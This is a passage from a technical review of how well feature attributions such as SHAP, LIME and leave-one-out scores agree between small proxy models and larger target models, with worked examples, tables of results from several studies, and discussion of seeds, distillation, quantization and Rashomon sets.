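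Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested for such preferences using randomly labelled texts, which gave the models nothing to learn. They made three datasets of 20-token sequences, one containing only periods and commas, and trained two small language models, BERT and ModernBERT, ten times each with different random seeds. As expected, the classifiers performed at chance level. The researchers then applied six explanation methods to each test sequence and counted how often each position and each type of token ranked as most important.

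An explanation method with no position bias would rank every position first equally often. Kamp and colleagues measured how far methods departed from this on a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1. The simplest gradient method scored as high as 0.66 and strongly favored the start of the text in some cases. Partition SHAP, a variant that evaluates words in nested groups, scored between 0.10 and 0.26 for position and between 0.02 and 0.22 for token type. ModernBERT's explanations generally had less position bias than BERT's but more bias towards particular tokens.

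The researchers repeated the test on a task that the models could learn, detecting statements about cause and effect. Each input contained three sentences, presented in all six orders so that no position was more informative than another. Both models had F1 scores above 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Explanations for BERT still leaned slightly towards the last sentence, especially when the text contained no causal statement. For ModernBERT on causal texts, Partition SHAP had a position bias of 0.11 and LIME only 0.01.

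The methods that differed most from the others usually had the strongest biases too, and Kamp and colleagues conclude that the methods themselves cause the bias. That conclusion is uncertain, because a classifier trained on random labels may pick up arbitrary preferences of its own, which a correct explanation would reveal. The favored positions also differed between seeds, and a preference can create false agreement only if both models share it. The study identifies a possible source of false agreement but not the size of its effect, because it did not measure how often BERT and ModernBERT agreed on the same input.

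Two rankings could agree more often than chance simply because the ranking method favors certain word positions. Suppose a method ranks the first of 20 words at the top for 40% of inputs on each model, and otherwise picks evenly among the rest. If the picks for the two models are unrelated, the top-ranked words still match on about 18% of inputs, compared with 5% for random rankings. To check for this effect, a researcher can compare the positions of the target's top words in one text with the positions of the proxy's top words in an unrelated text of the same length. Any overlap above chance can't come from the two models using the same words in the same text.

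### Averaging over many inputs

In the earlier loan example, the two models' rankings matched globally but not for either applicant, so the score depends on whether averaging comes before or after the comparison. Averaging the SHAP values and then comparing the rankings gives τ = 1, while comparing the rankings for each applicant and then averaging the τ values gives τ = −1.

Li and Ni found a similar problem in comparisons of language models. On one set of science questions, Qwen2-1.5B was 3.8 percentage points behind Llama-3.2-3B with no worked examples in the prompt, but 16.6 points ahead with two examples. Averaged over both settings, Qwen was 6.4 points ahead, which doesn't show that the order reversed.

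Even when researchers compare the rankings separately for each input, averaging the scores can hide large differences between inputs. When Krishna and colleagues compared explanation methods on a neural network trained on the criminal-justice data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple individual cases. An average ρ of 0.5 could mean moderate agreement on every input, or perfect agreement on half of them and none on the rest. Reporting the spread of scores as well as the average distinguishes these two possibilities.

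Calculating a single correlation across the SHAP values from all inputs can be even more misleading. Suppose the target's absolute SHAP values are 0.30 and 0.20 for the two words of one review, and 0.03 and 0.02 for the two words of another. The proxy's are 0.20 and 0.30 for the first review and 0.02 and 0.03 for the second, so it reverses the order in both. But the Pearson correlation across all four words is 0.82, because both models give larger values to the words of the first review.

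## Experiments that compare the top-ranked inputs directly

Researchers who compared the attributions of a smaller and a larger model on the same inputs found anything from chance-level overlap to correlations above 0.9.

### The top three words in Llama-2

*Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (Rai, Kothari and colleagues, 2025) compares three sizes of Llama-2, Meta's open language model, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Meta trained each size from scratch on the same two trillion tokens, so the smaller models are not cut-down copies of the largest. The researchers fine-tuned each model separately on two tasks. In language inference, the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In paraphrase identification, it predicts whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing.

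The 7B model was 85.5% accurate on inference and 89.0% on paraphrase, compared with 91.1% and 92.3% for the 70B model. For each test input, Rai and colleagues took the three most influential words from each model, ignored their order, and calculated the top-3 overlap. These are the averages:

| Models | Inference, SHAP | Inference, LIME | Paraphrase, SHAP | Paraphrase, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
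| 70B and 13B | 0.574 | 0.205 | 0.388 | 0.185 |
| 70B and 7B | 0.344 | 0.193 | 0.261 | 0.177 |
| 13B and 7B | 0.358 | 0.180 | 0.317 | 0.172 |

Two three-word lists have an overlap of 0.2 if they share one word and 0.5 if they share two. The SHAP lists from the 13B and 70B models therefore typically shared about two of three words on inference, while those from the 7B and 70B models shared little more than one on paraphrase.

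All of these scores are above chance. The inputs averaged about 25 tokens, and random rankings of 25 words have an expected overlap of 0.075. The real chance level is probably higher because the texts vary in length. For example, if half the texts had 12 words and half had 38, the average would still be 25, but the chance overlap would be about 0.11. Even the lowest LIME score is above that.

The models sometimes chose different labels, but this explains little of the difference between their SHAP rankings. When two models choose different labels, at least one is wrong, so the 70B and 7B models chose different labels on at most 23% of the inference pairs. Even if their SHAP overlap was zero on all of those pairs, it averaged no more than 0.45 on the rest.

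Rai and colleagues found low overlap at every K from 1 to 5, so the choice of three words doesn't explain it either. The models often disagreed even about the single most important word.

### No comparison between copies of the same size

Rai and colleagues conclude that a smaller model bases its predictions on different input features from a larger one in the same family. They did not compare two separately fine-tuned copies of the same model, so their experiment can't show how much of the difference comes from size. If two such copies of the 70B model had an overlap of 0.6, the 13B model, at 0.574, would match the target nearly as well as another copy of the target would.

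Similarity in size is also a poor guide to SHAP overlap within the paper's own results. The 70B and 13B models had the highest overlap on both tasks, even though the 70B model has over five times as many parameters as the 13B model, which has only about twice as many as the 7B model.

*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) includes a comparison of same-size models, but it measures attention, the weights a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens, instead of attributions. The per-token attention profiles of two models of different sizes, from the same family and trained on the same data, agreed at 0.89 on average. Those of same-size Pythia models that differed only in random seed agreed at 0.82. The Pythia comparison used longer texts, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but changing the seed may well change a model's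 attention as much as changing its size does.

Rai and colleagues also did not report a noise ceiling. They ran the comparison three times and found almost no variance, but an average over thousands of inputs is stable even if the individual rankings are not. The inference test set has about 10,000 pairs, so if the overlap on single inputs had a standard deviation of 0.35, the average would typically move by only 0.0035 between runs. Some of the disagreement, particularly for LIME, which uses random masks, may therefore be estimation error that would also appear between two runs on one model.

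### BERT and vision transformers

The same researchers compared BERT-Base, an older and much smaller language model, with four reduced versions of it. The top-3 overlaps with BERT-Base were:

| Smaller model | Inference, SHAP | Inference, LIME | Paraphrase, SHAP | Paraphrase, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| BERT-Medium | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| BERT-Mini | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
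| BERT-Tiny | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.51 |

BERT-Tiny, the smallest model, had the highest SHAP overlap with BERT-Base on natural language inference and the lowest on paraphrase, where its overlap of 0.08 was about what random rankings would produce. Testing it as a proxy only on inference would not have revealed the low overlap on paraphrase.

On the same paraphrase task, BERT-Tiny's LIME overlap was 0.51. Rai and colleagues note that LIME scores are higher than SHAP scores for BERT but lower for Llama-2, although BERT-Tiny on inference is an exception. The gap on paraphrase may arise because Kernel SHAP gives heavy weight to nearly empty inputs, while LIME gives most weight to nearly complete ones. BERT-Tiny might behave like BERT-Base on nearly complete questions but differently on fragments. This is a guess, and it would not explain the opposite pattern for Llama-2.

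Rai and colleagues compared three sizes of vision transformer, a model that processes an image as a sequence of patches. On two image datasets, they compared the models' top 10 patches out of 196. They ranked the patches with two methods other than SHAP. Occlusion covers part of the image and measures the change in output, and Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradients between a blank image and the real one.

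The highest overlap between any two models was 0.206, which corresponds to between three and four shared patches, and the lowest was 0.062, or about one. Random rankings would score about 0.03, so the models agreed more than chance, but far too little for one model's top ten to substitute for another's. Overlap is a harsh measure, though, because it counts neighboring patches of the same object as a mismatch.

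### AttriBoT: removing sentences instead of words

In an earlier experiment, reported in *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) found much closer agreement for models that answer a question from a supplied text. They computed a leave-one-out score for each sentence or paragraph, using the log-probability of the response as the model's output.

The main target was Llama 3.1 70B, with Llama models of 1B, 3B and 8B as proxies. The other target was Qwen 2.5 72B, with five proxies from 0.5B to 32B. The questions came from SQuAD 2.0, with an average of 50 sentences per text; HotpotQA, with 41 sentences; and QASPER, with 38 paragraphs.

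The target model always generated the response, and the proxy computed the probability of that response with and without each input sentence. Scoring the proxy's own response would be less useful, because knowing which sentence led a small model to answer "Austria" tells a researcher little about which one led the 70B model to answer "Vienna". The proxy can work even if it can't answer the question itself, as long as removing the same sentences makes the target's answer less likely under both models. To compute the proxy's scores, a researcher needs only the target's text, not its probabilities.

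On HotpotQA, the sentence scores of the 8B proxy had a Pearson correlation of 0.94 with those of the 70B target. The correlation was still 0.88 for the 1B proxy.

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel were mainly interested in the few sentences that matter most. To find them, they ran a statistical test for outliers on the target's scores. The test checks whether the largest score is too far from the average to be ordinary variation, removes it, and repeats the check on the next largest. They then used average precision to measure how well each proxy ranked these outliers. In their charts, average precision falls as the proxy gets smaller, but it stays above that of many alternative methods that need far more computation.

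The top half of a proxy's ranking contained 90% of the outliers (the most influential sentences), compared with 50% for a random half. The 8B proxy's top ten of 41 sentences contained 85% of the outliers, compared with about 24% expected for ten random sentences. A proxy can therefore produce a good shortlist for the target to rescore, but the 8B proxy's top ten omitted about one in seven outliers.

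The results for the Qwen target were similar. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel also tried proxies from a different family than the target, such as Mistral 7B for Llama 70B, and found they could be somewhat less accurate.

All of this evidence concerns leave-one-out scores, which can differ sharply from SHAP values when a text repeats information. If two sentences state the same fact, removing either one changes little, so both get low leave-one-out scores, while SHAP divides the credit between them. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel recommend deleting duplicates first for this reason. In HotpotQA, the sum of a paragraph's sentence scores correlated at 0.97 with the score for removing the whole paragraph. This suggests that sentences within a paragraph rarely overlap or interact much, so the two methods may give similar rankings on this dataset. The comparison didn't include masks that remove most of the text,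 which also affect SHAP values.

### Weaker agreement in later tests

The most similar later experiment, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), found less agreement. It also removed one sentence at a time, using BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions. The median agreement score between two models' attributions was 0.451 across all pairs of models and 0.399 among open models. Qwen 7B and 14B scored 0.561, even though they belong to the same family and one is only twice the size of the other. The highest score was 0.826, for Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, two releases of the same size.

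The paper also measured how removing a sentence changed the internal states of one representative pair of models. The size of the change was strongly correlated between the two models (r² = 0.86), but the shift towards "yes" or "no" was only weakly correlated (r² = 0.20). Removing a sentence can therefore have a large effect on both models without moving them towards the same answer.

This may be why AttriBoT's correlations were higher. In AttriBoT, removing a relevant sentence will usually make the target's answer less likely, so most large scores should be positive in both models. In a yes-or-no question, a relevant sentence can favor either answer, so the models can disagree more easily. No experiment has tested this explanation on the same models and texts.

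Rankings from different model families can be almost uncorrelated. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026) ranked adjectives by how much they affected the outputs of different models. The rank correlation was 0.123 between Phi-3 and Llama 3 70B and −0.036 between DeepSeek-R1 and o3. The highest was 0.440, between o3 and GPT-4o mini, both from OpenAI. These are global rankings of one kind of word, so they don't show how well the models would agree about the sentences in a single prompt.

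### The same mistakes in four sizes of Qwen3

Even within a model family, an input can push two models in opposite directions when only one of them makes a mistake. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, collected failures by Alibaba's Qwen3 0.6B. For each failure, they identified the first wrong token and a token that would have led to a correct answer. They then used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the gap between the model's scores for the two tokens back through the network to the inputs that contributed to it. Positive relevance favors the wrong token and negative relevance favors the correct one.

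In one failure, the 0.6B model wrote a comma even though the prompt prohibited commas. The word "commas" in the prompt had clear negative relevance in the 4B model but not in the 0.6B model.

Tan and colleagues compared four model sizes on the same 23 failures, all cases in which the relevance of the input tokens alone had not explained the mistake. They report that total relevance changed from positive to negative when a larger model corrected the mistake. For one mathematics problem, the averages over all layers were:

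| Model size | Total relevance | Relevance from other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.693 | 0.246 |
| 1.7B | −1.288 | −0.294 |
| 4B | 0.168 | −0.147 |
| 8B | −0.036 | −0.074 |

The last column covers the tokens before the prediction except the first, which often gets a large share of relevance regardless of the text. The total is positive again at 4B, so it does not fall steadily as the model grows.

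This change of sign is partly a result of the method, which divides the gap between the two tokens' scores into relevance values. Their total tends to turn negative when a model starts to prefer the correct token. The relevance from other tokens is more informative, because it suggests that the same context supported the wrong token in the 0.6B model and the correct one in the larger models.

In a separate comparison of three model sizes on an instruction-following benchmark, Tan and colleagues calculated the total relevance of the instructions, of the request, and of the answer so far. When the larger models corrected the mistake, all three totals were negative. When they did not, the totals were nearly identical across model sizes. Models that made the same choice therefore had similar totals, but their rankings of individual words could still differ.

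These relevance scores are not SHAP values, and *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that relevance propagation can also disagree with leave-one-out scores. The relevance results still suggest that when a small proxy gets an input wrong and the target gets it right, the proxy may give the wrong sign to the words that led the target to the correct answer.

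### Why high and low agreement can both be right

The three experiments that compared attributions across many inputs differ in almost every respect:

| Experiment | Ranked inputs | Output explained | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rai and colleagues, Llama-2 | Words | Score for a class | Top-3 overlap | 0.26 to 0.57 with SHAP |
| Liu, Kandpal and Raffel | Sentences or paragraphs | The target's own response | Pearson correlation | 0.88 to 0.94 |
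| *Surrogate Fidelity* | Sentences | Yes or no | Attribution agreement score | Median 0.45 |

**Measure.** The choice of measure alone can produce a gap this large. Suppose both models give one sentence out of 40 a score of 5, and their scores for the other 39 are unrelated, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The expected results for this one pair of rankings are:

| Measure | Score |
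|---|---|
| Average precision for the important sentence | 1.00 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.87 |
| Top-3 overlap | 0.23 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.07 |

The Pearson correlation is almost as high as that of AttriBoT's 1B proxy, even though the models agree about only one sentence.

On real data, too, two rankings can share most of their top features but order them differently. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared global SHAP and LIME rankings for a credit-risk system. The two top-ten lists shared eight features, but Kendall's τ for the order of those eight was only 0.43, and LIME's top feature ranked eleventh under SHAP.

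Similarly, a proxy's explanation can predict the target's labels on masked inputs well even when its ranking is wrong. In the invented review "slow but funny, moving film", the target's top word is "funny" and the proxy's is "moving". Suppose each model starts from 0.50 and adds the SHAP values of the words that remain. The two models then give the same label to 31 of the 32 masked versions of the review, differing only when "film" is the sole remaining word. The proxy's explanation would predict the target's label 97% of the time, even though the top-1 overlap is zero.

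These examples show that the results are compatible, but they don't show that the choice of measure caused the difference between them. *Surrogate Fidelity* provides some direct evidence, because it used two measures on the same pairs of models. On BoolQ, agreement between attributions was lower than agreement between predictions for every pair. However, the invented 40-sentence example can't explain the Llama-2 results. If those models had agreed on one dominant word and differed only on the rest, their top-1 overlap would have been high, but Rai and colleagues found that it was low.

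The explanation method affects how much two models' top-ranked inputs overlap. On inference, the overlap between Llama-2 70B and 13B was 0.574 with SHAP and 0.205 with LIME, using the same texts and measure. Estimation error might explain this difference, but that is still a guess. Estimation error could also contribute to the gap between Rai and colleagues' results and AttriBoT's, since AttriBoT's leave-one-out scores use no random masks and are almost exactly repeatable.

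Sentences may be easier to rank than single words because errors on individual words partly cancel out. Suppose a sentence has 16 words that each contribute 0.02, the contributions add up, and the proxy's errors on the words are independent with a standard deviation of 0.02. The typical error for one word is then as large as its contribution, while the whole sentence has a contribution of 0.32 and a typical error of 0.08. No one has checked whether contributions add up or errors are independent for these models. Using sentences does not ensure high agreement, since the median in *Surrogate Fidelity* was 0.45. That paper also tested single words to rule out sentence length as the cause of the low agreement.

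Proxy and target rankings may agree more easily when only a few inputs matter. A HotpotQA text contains several paragraphs that are irrelevant to the question, and AttriBoT's average precision counts only the sentences that stand out. AttriBoT's rankings also matched the sentences people marked as important better than they matched the target's own ranking, so much of the agreement may come from evidence that any competent reader would find.

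The results of Rai and colleagues fit this explanation. The researchers say that the important signals in language inference are often concentrated in a few words, such as negations, while those in paraphrase identification are spread across both questions. SHAP overlap was higher on inference for all three pairs of Llama-2 models and all four pairs of BERT models. The explanation remains a conjecture, however, because the two tasks also differ in their texts and number of classes, and no experiment here varied sparsity alone.

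Tan and colleagues ran a small, direct test on a single model of how much the ranking depends on the output being explained. For each of 12 failures, they tried three other plausible pairs in place of the output tokens being compared. On average, 7.51 of the ten input tokens that most favored the wrong answer stayed in the top ten, so a slight change in the comparison replaced about a quarter of the list.

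Scoring the target's response on both models avoids this problem. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) points out that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt by chance, and scoring the same response on both models avoids that noise too. AttriBoT's proxies never scored their own answers, so it is unknown how much of its high agreement comes from using the target's response.

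**Fine-tuning.** Rai and colleagues trained each Llama-2 model separately on the task, while Liu, Kandpal and Raffel used general instruction-tuned models as released. Separate fine-tuning could lead two models to rely on different words that predict the label equally well. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, the attention of a base model and its instruction-tuned version agreed at 0.97, more closely than that of models that differed only in their seed. This is only weak evidence against a large effect, because training a model to follow instructions is different from training it to choose among three labels, and similar attention doesn't guarantee similar SHAP values. To settle this, researchers would need to fine-tune several copies of the same pretrained model and compare their top words.

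## How far attributions differ between equally accurate models

Besides size, a 7B proxy and a 70B target usually differ in their starting weights and the order of their training examples, and often in their training data. To find out how much of the disagreement between their attributions comes from size, researchers need to know how well copies of one network agree when they differ only in random seed, the number that sets the starting weights and other random choices. Rai and colleagues lacked this baseline for Llama-2.

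If a proxy's SHAP rankings match the target's about as closely as those of equally accurate copies of the target match each other, a larger proxy will probably not help much. If they match much less closely, the difference in size or training data is affecting the rankings.

The clearest baselines come from smaller models that classify images or rows of a table.

### Networks retrained with a new seed

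Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, retrained image classifiers while changing only the seed, the order of the training images, or the dropout rate (the share of units that training switches off at random). They computed SHAP values for each copy, then trained a logistic regression to tell which of two copies a set of SHAP values came from. If M is the accuracy of that regression, the consistency of the two copies is

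1 − 2 × |M − 0.5|.

It is 1 if the regression can only guess and 0 if it is always right.

On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, copies of a small convolutional network were about 99% accurate but had an average consistency of only 0.07. Copies of ResNet18, a larger network, had a consistency of 0. Support vector machines scored 0.94, as expected, because their training problem has a single best solution and so the seed has little effect. Copies of one pretrained network, DenseNet-121, that Watson and colleagues fine-tuned on chest X-rays had a consistency of 0.33, so the regression identified the right copy about 83% of the time.

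These figures don't measure agreement between rankings. If a corner pixel's SHAP value is always 0.001 in one copy and always 0.002 in the other, the regression can distinguish the copies perfectly from that pixel alone, even if both rank all the pixels identically.

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, compared feature rankings between neural networks. For each of five tabular datasets, they trained 500 networks with different seeds and another 500 with one training example left out for each. They drew 24 networks at a time, compared all 276 pairs, and counted how many of the top five features each pair shared for the same input. As a baseline, they compared a single network's top features for two unrelated inputs.

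| Dataset | Top five shared: unrelated inputs, one network | Top five shared: new seed | Top five shared: one example left out | Spearman's ρ: new seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Seizure | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| Warfarin | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Adult (income) | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

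On the Adult dataset, two networks trained with different seeds shared about four of their top five features. On German Credit they shared between one and two, hardly more than one network's top fives for two unrelated applicants had in common. Leaving out one training example changed about half of the top five. German Credit has only 800 examples, which may be too few to determine which features a network relies on.

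Black and colleagues ranked features by gradient instead of SHAP value. The gradient is the change in output for a tiny change in the input. They also proved that two networks can assign the same label to every input and still have completely different gradients almost everywhere. SHAP values depend on outputs for masked inputs, so they could be more or less stable than gradients.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) separated the sources of randomness by training sets of 100 networks, varying only one of the starting weights, data order or dropout pattern in each set. They compared attributions between pairs of networks using four methods other than SHAP, and only where both networks predicted the same class. On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally reduced the overlap between top features the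 most. On images, the three sources had more similar effects. The sets with the most nearly equally accurate networks did not necessarily have the lowest agreement between attributions, so researchers can't infer how stable a ranking is from how many models fit the data well.

Apicella and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bogaert and colleagues in which explanations for the same text inputs differed greatly between language models with similar accuracy but different training settings.

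### SHAP rankings of table columns

Researchers use SHAP most on tabular data, where the stability of a ranking depends on the kind of model and on which part of the ranking matters. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared global SHAP rankings of 47 features across 190 pairs of seeds. Over the full ranking, Spearman's ρ averaged 0.917 for a linear model and 0.76 to 0.79 for two kinds of tree ensemble (models that combine many decision trees). Many features had SHAP values near zero in the tree ensembles, and their order was mostly noise.

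The top of the ranking was much more stable for tree models than for a small neural network. The top-5 overlap was 0.80 for gradient-boosted trees, 0.76 for random forests, and 0.38 for the neural network. Random rankings of 47 features would have an overlap of about 0.06. A neural network retrained at the same size therefore typically kept two or three of its top five features.

SHAP rankings were more stable on other datasets. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Football Performance Analysis* (2026), rankings on elite football data had an average ρ across seeds of 0.990 for random forests and 0.909 for neural networks. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025), the most important variable for predicting credit card default ranked first in 96 of 100 models and second in the other four, but the ranks of variables in the middle varied.

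Correlated features are a common reason for unstable rankings, because a model can rely on either of two nearly identical columns without losing accuracy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 50 copies of XGBoost, a gradient-boosting program, on breast cancer data. Two measurements of tumor cells, worst perimeter and worst area, had a correlation of 0.98, and their SHAP order flipped between copies at a rate of 48%. Three other pairs with correlations of at least 0.96 flipped at rates of 28% to 42%. According to the paper, each ranking still faithfully described the model it came from, though it did not necessarily hold for the other copies.

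Changing the type of model can lower agreement further. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, then compared their local SHAP rankings on inputs that all five gave the same label. The average ρ was 0.68 between tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. Across all pairs, 77% differed in at least one of the top three features. Because the models only had to agree on the label, their predicted probabilities could still differ considerably.

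In a further comparison, the average ρ was 0.55 between two neural networks and 0.51 between a neural network and a tree-based or linear model. Two neural networks therefore disagreed almost as much as a neural network and a different type of model. Thackshanaramana also reports perfect agreement between XGBoost models trained with different seeds, but XGBoost makes few random choices under its default settings, so those models were probably identical.

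Some of the disagreement in studies that use Kernel SHAP may be estimation error. In one test in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026), two runs on the same network had different top features in 42.9% of comparisons on a credit dataset. On two other datasets, the most common top feature ranked first in about 96% of runs.

### Distilled, pruned and quantized copies

Researchers can make a proxy from the target by distilling, quantizing, or pruning it, instead of choosing a separately trained model. Pruning means removing some of the target's weights and training the rest a little longer.

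Park, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Attribution Preservation in Network Compression for Reliable Network Interpretation*, distilled and pruned VGG16, an image classifier. They compared the networks using Grad-CAM, which makes a heat map of the image regions that contribute most to a class. Each network's results cover only the images it classified correctly.

| Network | Classification score (mean average precision) | Cosine similarity to the original's heat maps | Hottest point lies on the object |
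|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.8 | 1 | 80.2% |
| Pruned, about 3% of weights left | 87.4 | 0.790 | 75.4% |
| Distilled, half as wide | 83.8 | 0.705 | 72.0% |
| Distilled, a quarter as wide | 81.3 | 0.650 | 68.9% |
| Distilled, an eighth as wide | 76.9 | 0.563 | 67.3% |

The distilled networks' heat maps became less similar to the original's as the networks got smaller. The pruned network's heat maps were closer to the original's than those of the half-width distilled network, although a half-width network has roughly a quarter of the original's weights. This may be because the pruned network inherited its weights from the original, while the distilled networks started from random ones. But the pruned network was also more accurate, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of inheriting weights.

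Park and colleagues then trained the copies to also match the original's heat maps. This raised the similarity to 0.842 for the smallest distilled network and 0.920 for the pruned one, and improved the copies' classification scores. The training required access to the original's internals, which a closed model doesn't provide.

Park and colleagues did not include an independently trained network of the same size, so the experiment doesn't show whether a derived copy is better. The similarity scores are also hard to judge without that comparison. These heat maps have no negative values, so even unrelated ones have a cosine similarity above zero.

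Standard distillation trains the smaller network to match the target on ordinary inputs, but SHAP values depend on masked ones. Rai and colleagues compared four small models with BERT-Base. DistilBERT, which was distilled from BERT-Base, had the lowest SHAP overlap with it on language inference and the highest on paraphrase. A researcher could add masked inputs to the distillation data, which would make the smaller network a fitted surrogate.

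The theoretical case for using quantized copies as proxies is stronger. If rounding the weights barely changes the output on any masked input, the 2e rule implies that the signed order of features stays the same, except for pairs with very close SHAP values. Researchers still need to test whether this condition holds.

There is some evidence that quantization affects explanations in language models. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) tested explanations in which models such as Qwen2.5-7B name the important parts of their own input. On average, these explanations became less faithful after quantization, with larger drops in smaller models, and no quantization method was consistently best. But such explanations are very different from SHAP values, and their faithfulness to the quantized model does not show whether they agree with the original model's explanations.

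A quantized copy is therefore probably a safer proxy than an independently trained model, because it keeps the target's weights in rounded form. The case for a lightly pruned copy is similar but weaker. For a heavily pruned or distilled copy, the evidence here doesn't show any advantage. To test for one, researchers could train two small networks of the same design, one on the target's outputs and one on the original labels, and compare both with the target.

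Quantization is the safest option, but it saves the least. A 70B model stored at four bits per weight still needs about 35 gigabytes, and each run still uses all 70 billion weights. Researchers can't quantize or prune a closed model themselves, so they can only distill it from its outputs, which means paying for queries.

### Orderings that all good models share

The existence of many equally accurate models with conflicting explanations is sometimes called model indeterminacy. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel use the term in the title of their 2022 paper *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, which *X Hacking* (2024) cites.

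One response is to average several models, which Black and colleagues found roughly doubled the agreement between attributions on key measures. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) also found that averaging made explanations more similar. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) reports steadier rankings from averaging the models before computing feature importance, using SAGE and another global measure. For SHAP values, it doesn't matter whether the averaging comes before or after, because linearity makes the SHAP values of the averaged output equal to the average of the models' SHAP values. But averaging many proxies only makes the ranking a more stable description of the average proxy, which may still differ from the target.

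Averaging attributions across models can also hide a justified disagreement. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) trained five networks on artificial data in which two features were equally important by design. Four networks ranked the second feature above the first, and so did their average. The fifth, which was the second most accurate, reversed the order.

Laberge and colleagues therefore propose reporting only the orderings on which all good models agree. They set a limit on the error and consider every model of a given type that stays within it, a collection known as a *Rashomon set*. Here is an invented example with three models that score the same loan application:

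| Feature | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.30 | +0.22 | +0.26 |
| Savings | +0.20 | +0.27 | +0.21 |
| Age | +0.05 | +0.08 | +0.04 |

All three models rank income and savings above age, so we can report both orderings. The order of income and savings differs between models, so we leave that pair unranked. A ranking with unranked pairs is called a *partial order*. Averaging would put income first, at 0.26 against 0.23 for savings, and hide this difference. If one model gave age a negative value, Laberge and colleagues would drop age entirely, because they keep only features whose attributions have the same sign in every model.

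Laberge and colleagues can check every good model exactly for some simple types of model, including additive ones, in which each feature contributes separately to the output. For random forests, they check a large subset of the good models. In one test, they predicted house prices from 15 features and accepted models whose error was at most 200 dollars above the best model's. For one expensive house, overall quality ranked first in every accepted model, but the order of the next three features differed between models. A looser error limit admits more models, and fewer orderings hold across all of them.

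If the target belongs to the set, every reported ordering holds for the target by definition. Checking only a sample of the set gives a probability instead of a guarantee. Suppose the target and five sampled models come from the same training process. Each of the six is equally likely to be the only one that disagrees about a given pair of features, so the chance that the five sampled models agree and the target disagrees is at most one in six.

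A small proxy and a large target come from different training processes, and the proxy may not be accurate enough to belong to the same set of equally accurate models. On language inference, Llama-2 7B was 5.6 percentage points less accurate than the 70B model, while the largest gap Apicella and colleagues allowed was three points. Small models can also share a weakness that the target lacks, and then they will agree on an ordering that is wrong for the target. In the loan example, a target with SHAP values of +0.12 for income, +0.10 for savings and +0.31 for age would change the score by about as much as the three models do, but both orderings those models agree on would be wrong for it.

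Laberge and colleagues fitted their own models to the published scores of COMPAS, a proprietary system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They used these models to explain why a 22-year-old Black man had received a higher score than a 54-year-old white man. Age contributed most to the difference in every model that fit well. Race raised the younger man's score in the best-fitting model but lowered it in others that fit nearly as well. The researchers caution against treating these results as facts about COMPAS, which uses 137 factors. Their models used seven, so their agreement is no evidence of how COMPAS uses the rest.

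## Rankings of training examples computed on small models

Researchers also use small models to rank training data for larger ones, and they can test these rankings by retraining the larger model and measuring what changes. An *influence ranking* orders training examples by their estimated effect on the trained model's behavior, whereas a SHAP ranking orders the parts of one input to a fixed model. The evidence in this section therefore applies to SHAP rankings only by analogy.

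### How researchers score a training example

To see the effect of masking a word, a researcher runs the same model again. To see the effect of removing a training example, the researcher has to train a new model. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, describe a direct but expensive approach called a *datamodel*. The researcher trains a model on each of many random subsets of the data and records its loss (a measure of error) on one test example. A linear equation fitted to these results then gives every training example i a weight τᵢ:

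predicted loss after training on subset D = Σ τᵢ, summed over the examples in D.

This resembles the linear equation in Kernel SHAP, with training examples in place of words and a whole training run in place of each query.

Cheaper methods use gradients, which here measure how the loss changes when each of the model's weights changes slightly. One is TracIn, which Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, write as

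score = Σₜ ηₜ ⟨gradient for the training example, gradient for the test example⟩.

The sum runs over saved stages of training, ηₜ is the step size at each stage, and the brackets denote the inner product. Suppose a model has two weights and the gradient for the test example is (2, 1). A training example with gradient (1, 1) has an inner product of 3 with it, so training on that example should lower the test loss. One with gradient (−1, 1) has an inner product of −1, so training on it should raise the loss. *Influence functions* also take the curvature of the loss into account. All these methods require a lot of computation for models with billions of weights, so researchers use proxies.

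### The same change in training data at two scales

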